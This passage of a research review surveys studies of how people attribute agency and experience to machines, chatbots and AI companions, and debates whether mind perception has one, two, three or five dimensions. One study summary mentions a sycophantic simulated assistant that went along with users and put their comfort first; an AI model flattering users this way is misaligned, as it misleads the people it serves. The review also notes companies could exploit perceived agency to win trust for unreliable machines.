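Researchers with no connection to Gray had applied the framework to games ten years earlier. In *The Importance of Cognition and Affect for Artificially Intelligent Decision Makers*, de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2014) had 187 business students play six rounds of the ultimatum game with a computer agent. In each round, the student offered the agent part of a pot of 20 lottery tickets, and if the agent refused, neither got any. Some agents decided as they "intended", while others rolled a die. Some showed joy, sadness or anger depending on the offer, and others kept a neutral face.

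| Average offer, as a percentage of the pot | Emotional face | Neutral face |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides as it intends | 42.1 | 36.5 |
| Agent rolls a die | 31.5 | 27.1 |

Intention raised offers by about ten percentage points and emotion by about five, with no sign that one effect depended on the other. De Melo and colleagues also had the students rate the agents on 24 traits. Intentional agents scored higher on agency but not significantly higher on experience, and the reverse was true of emotional agents. Each manipulation therefore changed the dimension it was meant to change.

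It is less clear that perceived mind caused the higher offers. An agent that rolls a die accepts half of all offers whatever their size, so a selfish player has no reason to offer it anything, but an intentional agent may refuse a low offer. Players could also see from the emotional faces how the agent regarded their last offer. They may have offered more simply to get their offers accepted. An ultimatum offer depends on both generosity and a prediction of how the other side will respond, which may be why both dimensions affected it here. Oudah and colleagues could separate the dimensions by using two different games.

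César Hidalgo and colleagues, another independent group, examined how people judge a machine's mistakes. They had concluded from more than 80 earlier experiments that people judge humans largely by their intentions and machines largely by the outcome. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) asked whether perceived mind explains the difference. They analysed responses from 625 people in the United Kingdom who read about "Alice", either a human or one of four machines that combined high or low agency with high or low experience. In nine scenarios, Alice did things such as digging up a grave she hadn't noticed, giving women smaller raises, or injuring a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a falling tree.

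Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each act was. Zhang and colleagues then estimated how wrongness depends on harm (H) and intention (I), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below shows the wrongness their equations give for a pure accident with the worst possible outcome (H = 1, I = 0).

| Alice | Estimated wrongness | Worst accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI | 0.37 |
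| Machine with high agency | 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI | 0.41 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I | 0.58 |

People were nearly as forgiving of an accident by the high-agency machine as of one by a human, but they were much harsher on the low-agency machine. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the average distance from the human equation was 0.030 for the high-agency machine and 0.068 for the low-agency machine.

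These equations omit experience because none of its effects was significant in both versions of the analysis. One version did find that experience increased the weight of harm, so it may still have an effect. Zhang and colleagues recognise that the scenarios also favoured finding effects of agency, because Alice always acts and nobody does anything to her. They point out that a company could use the result to deflect criticism by describing its machine in whatever way makes people judge its errors more leniently.

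### Chatbots and AI companions

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), reports four vignette experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant". The autonomous version of Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, while the sentient version had moods and enjoyed a cool breeze. Two experiments varied one capacity each, and the other two combined them.

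Sentience made people ascribe much more mind to Corion than autonomy did. Both made people somewhat more willing to say that AI systems deserve fair and respectful treatment. Autonomy made AI in general seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three. In the uncanny valley studies, feeling was the unnerving capacity, but finding one machine creepy is different from thinking that AI may harm future generations. It makes sense for independent action to matter more to the second judgment.

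Autonomy had no effect on support for banning advanced AI, while sentience raised it in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no difference in the last. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the arrival of ChatGPT may have changed reactions between experiments. They cite Gray's dimensions of agency and experience but did not measure them. Instead, they used their own scales for autonomy and sentience, and a general mind scale. Autonomy and sentience resemble agency and experience but are not identical to them. Agency, for example, includes memory and communication, which a machine can have without choosing its own goals.

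Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, measured agency and experience with items from the 2007 survey. They recruited 46 people at fairs, shops, a museum and similar places. Each person read either that "Jackie", a companion on the Replika app, had a mind and emotions or that it was only a program, and then chatted with it for 15 minutes. Before the chat, participants rated AI in general as having moderate agency (4.24 out of 7) and little experience (2.31).

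Banks and Li distinguish two things people might get from a companion: a sense of being in step with someone, and a sense of being inspired or improved. People who read that Jackie had a mind rated it higher on the first (p = 0.04), but not on the second. Prior belief that AI can feel was also associated with the sense of being in step, and prior belief that AI can think and plan was associated with the sense of being improved.

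The pattern resembles the split between altruism and trust, but the evidence is weak. Participants' descriptions of Jackie did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the text may have barely changed their beliefs. The two kinds of companionship were also strongly correlated (r = 0.78), so it is hard to establish separate links to agency and experience with so few participants. Only two participants regularly used an AI companion, so the study is about first impressions.

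*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,400 simulated conversations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. The researchers gave each simulated user either no added characteristic or one of 13, such as extraversion or little knowledge of AI. They also varied the assistant's style and whether it remembered facts about the user. A classifier then marked each message that treated someone as having a mind. The researchers had trained it on another model's labels and checked it against human coders.

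About 34 percent of user messages treated the assistant as having a mind. Nine user characteristics raised the share, led by attachment anxiety (13.4 percentage points), extraversion (12.1) and an unmet need for company (10.2). The last result fits the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, in which loneliness leads people to see minds in things. A sycophantic assistant, which went along with the user and put the user's comfort first, wrote as if it had a mind much more often, but sycophancy did not significantly change how often users treated it as having one.

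Yan and colleagues present the results only as hypotheses to test on people. Attachment anxiety raised the share by 24 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and by 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did, so the choice of model mattered more than most of the characteristics. The study also counted questions such as "What do you think?" as attributing a mind, although people may ask them out of habit. It cites the 2007 survey for the general idea of mind attribution but does not score agency and experience separately, so it cannot test whether the distinction matters in conversation.

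### The distinction in AI ethics

In AI ethics, researchers mainly use the two dimensions to warn against inferring that a system can suffer because it seems capable. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of treating AI as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can be competent, or act as an agent, without having feelings or a welfare of its own, so seeming capable doesn't make it a moral patient. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, to avoid implying that it has humanlike intentions or moral responsibility.

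People do seem to infer sentience from autonomy. In the experiment that varied only Corion's autonomy, participants who read that it was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it was not, although the descriptions did not mention feelings. When later experiments stated whether Corion could feel, autonomy had only a small effect on perceived sentience, so clear information about each capacity probably helps limit this inference. Freire and colleagues recommend descriptions of this kind, limited to abilities the system has demonstrated.

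Other researchers draw nearly opposite lessons for design. Oudah and colleagues advise giving machines facial expressions where people need to treat them altruistically, and a sense of agency where people need to trust them. But their participants trusted a bot because of one sentence about planning, which was no evidence of whether it would return the money. A designer could use the same method to win trust for an unreliable machine.

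Banks and Li question the legal requirement that companion apps keep reminding users they are talking to an AI, because they think the reminders could harm people who get real support from a companion. This is possible, but an experiment that did not test reminders, and in which 46 people had one short conversation with a chatbot, is little reason to drop them.

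## Rating surveys that test whether there are two dimensions

Most research on machines assumes the dimensions of agency and experience and studies their effects. The evidence that people perceive minds along exactly these two dimensions comes from surveys in which people rate many mental capacities. Researchers using differently designed surveys have found one, two, three and, in one case, five dimensions.

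### What the 2007 analysis could show

In the 2007 survey, each respondent judged a single capacity, and Gray and colleagues analysed the average ratings. If the people who judged joy ranked the dog above the frog and the frog above the robot, and a different group gave the same order for pain, the analysis would put joy and pain on the same dimension. But nobody judged both, so the result wouldn't show that anyone thinks a creature that feels pain can also feel joy.

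Having only 13 characters also limits how many dimensions the analysis can find. It can separate two capacities only if some characters have one without the other. The dog, the infant and the adults can all feel both hunger and fear, so the average ratings for the two rise and fall together, however people think hunger and fear are related. Kismet was the only machine, so any dimension specific to machines would depend on its ratings alone.

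Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016) point out in *Varieties of experience* that guidelines for this kind of analysis recommend far more observations per variable. They would not expect such a small table to yield much more than one dimension.

The list of capacities also had gaps, such as seeing and hearing. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, adds that some capacities, such as consciousness and embarrassment, fitted both dimensions almost equally well. He also considers the agency dimension a mixture, because memory and recognising emotions are not obviously kinds of agency.

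### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, reversed the original procedure by having each person rate only one or two characters, but on 40 capacities, including close versions of the original 18. In the first study, 405 Americans rated either a beetle or a robot from 0 to 6. People disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and the analysis depends on disagreement, because if everyone gives a human adult the highest rating on every capacity, the ratings can't show which capacities go together.

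Another 406 people repeated the study, and 400 more rated the beetle and the robot side by side. In the fourth study, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, ranging from a stapler to a human adult. All four studies produced three groups of capacities:

- Body: hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, but also free will.
- Heart: embarrassment, pride and guilt, but also self-restraint and telling right from wrong.
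- Mind: seeing, hearing and remembering, but also working toward a goal.

Each group combines kinds of experience with kinds of agency, so the two models sort the same ratings differently:

| Capacity | Agency–experience | Body–heart–mind |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling pain | Experience | Body |
| Feeling embarrassed | Experience | Heart |
| Telling right from wrong | Agency | Heart |
| Remembering things | Agency | Mind |

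In the two-dimensional model, someone who thinks a robot has a good memory but can't tell right from wrong gives it a middling score for agency, so a researcher might expect that person to hold the robot partly responsible for what it does. In the three-part model, the same answers produce a high score for mind and a low one for heart, which suggests the person sees the robot as capable but without a conscience. Participants did answer roughly like this, readily agreeing that robots can see things and sense temperatures, but not that robots have free will or can tell right from wrong.

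The three groups also affect how to read earlier experiments. The supercomputer that unnerved people in Gray and Wegner's uncanny valley study could feel hunger and fear, both of which belong to the body group. Weisman and colleagues suggest that people may be comfortable with machines that perceive things but uneasy about machines with bodily or social feelings. If so, "experience" is too broad a term for what unnerves people.

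Weisman and colleagues went back to the 2007 procedure to test whether their new result came from the longer list of capacities or from the new procedure. Ratings of the original 18 capacities by 248 people produced dimensions close to agency and experience, as did ratings of all 40 capacities by 549 people. The difference between the new result and the 2007 result therefore comes mainly from the procedure.

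They conclude that both models may be right, with agency and experience describing how people compare kinds of beings, and body, heart and mind describing how people organise a being's capacities. This concession matters a great deal for research on machines, because many of the experiments compare a machine with a person, such as HealthComp with Dr. Jones.

The three-part result may partly reflect the difference between the beetle and the robot, because the first three studies pooled the ratings of those two characters. In the first study, for example, "doing computations" had a strong negative loading on the body group (−0.73), presumably because people thought robots compute and beetles get hungry.

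Weisman and colleagues originally planned to analyse each character separately, but decided that this would miss important differences between them. When they also ran the separate analyses, the most reliable finding was that people distinguish emotion from perception. The evidence for dividing experience is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly three groups, although the fourth study, which used 21 entities, depends much less on any one contrast.

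### Three dimensions or five

Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, also found three dimensions. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, including a robot, a rabbit and a large company, on 28 capacities. To decide how many dimensions to keep, he used parallel analysis, which shuffles the ratings many times to see how large a dimension chance alone can produce. Three were larger than that:

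- Affect, such as hunger, pain, anger and joy.
- Moral and Mental Regulation, such as having values, feeling shame, deliberating and choosing.
- Reality Interaction, such as perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating.

The same three appeared when 415 people rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 capacities.

Malle matches his dimensions to Weisman and colleagues' body, heart and mind, but he interprets them differently. Weisman and colleagues found that neither agency nor experience formed a single group. He thinks experience stays mostly intact as Affect, and only agency splits in two. He also questions their labels, since almost half of the main "body" items are basic emotions such as anger, and "heart" includes self-restraint. The studies also group some capacities differently. Love, for example, belonged with guilt and moral judgment in three of Weisman's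 four studies, but with pain and hunger in Malle's second.

Malle found five dimensions when he asked which capacities people would *want* a robot to have. Affect split into negative feelings and positive social ones, and the moral dimension split into moral and social cognition. This is plausible, because someone who thinks a robot can feel neither anger nor gratitude might still like it to feel gratitude. But parallel analysis suggested three dimensions here too. Malle chose five because he couldn't make sense of the three, so the number of dimensions depends partly on the researcher's judgment.

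### A single dimension

Others think mind perception has only one dimension. In *Expanding the Mind Club*, Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau report three studies in which 270 people rated 40 entities, including animals, rocks, Google and the United Nations. The full paper, *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022), presents them as four studies and adds three entities to the last. A single dimension, from no mind to a highly developed mind, accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the variance. When the researchers forced a second dimension, the two roughly matched agency and experience, but the model fitted poorly and the second eigenvalue was below 1.

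Every participant rated every entity on every capacity, so the data could have shown how individuals group capacities. But Tzelios and colleagues averaged the ratings across participants before counting dimensions, as Gray and colleagues had done.

They also used only six to nine capacities, which makes it hard for a second dimension to reach an eigenvalue of 1. In 2007, the second dimension accounted for 8 percent of the variance of 18 capacities, an eigenvalue of 1.46. With six capacities, the same 8 percent would be an eigenvalue of 0.48, and by this rule the 2007 survey would have found one dimension too. The cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because the full paper used nine other methods and nearly all of them pointed to one dimension. But rating chairs and rocks alongside human adults probably makes the difference between having a mind and not having one look larger. Tzelios and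 colleagues accept that more capacities might have changed the result.

A single scale also hides differences that matter for machines. Apple's assistant Siri ranked just below viruses and bacteria, but that ranking can't show whether people think Siri remembers things and never gets hungry. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people credited every robot with more agency than a human fetus but less experience, a pattern that a single scale can't represent.

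Finding one large dimension doesn't rule out smaller ones within it. Pupils who do well in mathematics tend to do well in languages too, but these are still different subjects. When Pauketat and colleagues varied only whether Corion was sentient, ratings of its mind, autonomy and sentience were strongly correlated (r = 0.78 to 0.89), but the researchers also reported a three-dimensional structure.

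### Differences between cultures

Most of these surveys recruited Americans or university students, but *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (ojalehto, Medin and García, 2017) reports interviews with 24 adults from the Ngöbe, an indigenous people of Panama, as well as 35 American students. Participants ranked 14 entities on six capacities from the 2007 survey. Three came from the experience dimension (fear, pain and hunger) and three from the agency dimension (memory, communication and morality), which the researchers call cognition.

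The students credited robots and computers with the cognitive capacities 40 percent of the time and with the capacities to feel 8 percent of the time. For the Ngöbe, the figures were 17 and 12 percent, and the difference was not significant. Rankings on cognition and experience were correlated for every kind of entity among the Ngöbe (r = 0.55 to 0.69), but only for humans among the students (r = 0.43).

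ojalehto and colleagues think the Ngöbe judge agency by how a thing interacts with its surroundings, while Americans judge it by what goes on inside. To test this, they asked some participants about hunger "for food or nutrients", for example, instead of just hunger. This wording led the Ngöbe to credit more entities with the capacities, but made no significant difference to the students.

The idea of a machine that thinks but doesn't feel may therefore come more naturally to Americans than to the Ngöbe. But the Ngöbe did distinguish thinking from feeling, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They credited plants with feeling more often than with cognition (85 versus 59 percent). The samples were also small, and the Ngöbe may have been less familiar with robots.

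The three-part model of body, heart and mind has a similar problem. According to Tzelios and colleagues, a later study by Weisman and others found that it fitted American samples better than samples from other countries.

### What people say and what they do

Rating surveys record only what people are willing to say. Someone who denies that a chatbot has a mind may still thank it or try not to offend it. Banks and Li review research that compares direct questions with indirect measures, such as the Sally–Anne task, in which a character doesn't know that someone has moved an object. Participants who expect the character to look in the old place are treating it as having beliefs of its own. In this research, most indirect measures did not match what people said about a robot's mind, and only those concerning feelings did.

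This is a problem for any model based on ratings, but some indirect evidence favours two dimensions. In *Dimensions of mind perception in faces*, Wang (2019) used association tests, which typically measure how quickly people sort faces together with words. Participants automatically associated artificial faces and dog faces with less mind than human faces, and the size of the difference varied separately for agency and experience. However, the researcher chooses the words beforehand, so a test built around two dimensions can't reveal a third.

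### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists have another two-part model of how people judge each other. Warmth is how well someone's goals seem to fit with one's own, and competence is how effectively they seem to pursue their goals. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested whether these judgments predict which AI partners people choose.

In their third study, 301 people played a game for money with an AI agent. A player earned three points for taking any coin, and the other player earned two points only if the coin was the taker's own colour. The researchers had trained some agents to be selfish and others to consider both players' rewards. They also made some agents clumsy by replacing half their moves with random ones. After one round, participants rated the agent and chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

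Each one-unit increase in perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of choosing to play with the agent again, but perceived competence made no significant difference. The two ratings together predicted the choice better than the participant's score did. In the first two studies, participants compared agents and slightly preferred those that seemed less competent.

Warmth differs from experience. A frightened dog that bites, for example, has feelings but doesn't seem warm. McKee and colleagues did not measure agency and experience, so their studies can't show which model predicts better. But the studies suggest that people choosing an AI partner care about its apparent intentions towards them, which neither agency nor experience captures well.

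### The case for keeping two dimensions

Gray and his co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply to Weisman, Malle or Tzelios, and Gray's later work on machines continues to use agency and experience. In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) also found dimensions of emotion and intelligence that correspond to experience and agency. They avoided questions about capacities such as hunger, because people may see a mind in a robot without thinking it has biological needs. Tzelios and colleagues, however, list the paper among those that support three dimensions.

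In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants rated the original 18 capacities from 2007 after a game, and their ratings produced one factor for experience (43 percent of the variance) and one for agency (19 percent). The first experiment in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* produced three factors before the researchers limited the analysis to two, but the second experiment produced the same two factors. Both papers relied on the 2007 capacities, so neither could have revealed a separate dimension for perception.

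The morality item varies the most in which factor it belongs to. It belonged to agency in the 2007 study, to experience in the study with the game, and to a third factor, along with understanding emotions, in the first experiment on harming robots. This inconsistency matters because the framework links agency to moral responsibility.

A simple model can also be worth keeping if it predicts what people do. *Perceived AGI* (2026) defends its own four dimensions this way, calling them "a useful engineering basis" while accepting that the true number is unsettled. For agency and experience, the best evidence of this kind comes from Oudah and colleagues' games, in which people gave more money to robots that could feel pain and placed more trust in robots that could plan.

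That result is hard to explain with a single scale of mind, but it doesn't favour two dimensions over three, because Weisman's and Malle's models also separate pain from planning. A better test would vary two capacities that only one of the models separates, such as pain and embarrassment, and measure whether people treat the robots differently.
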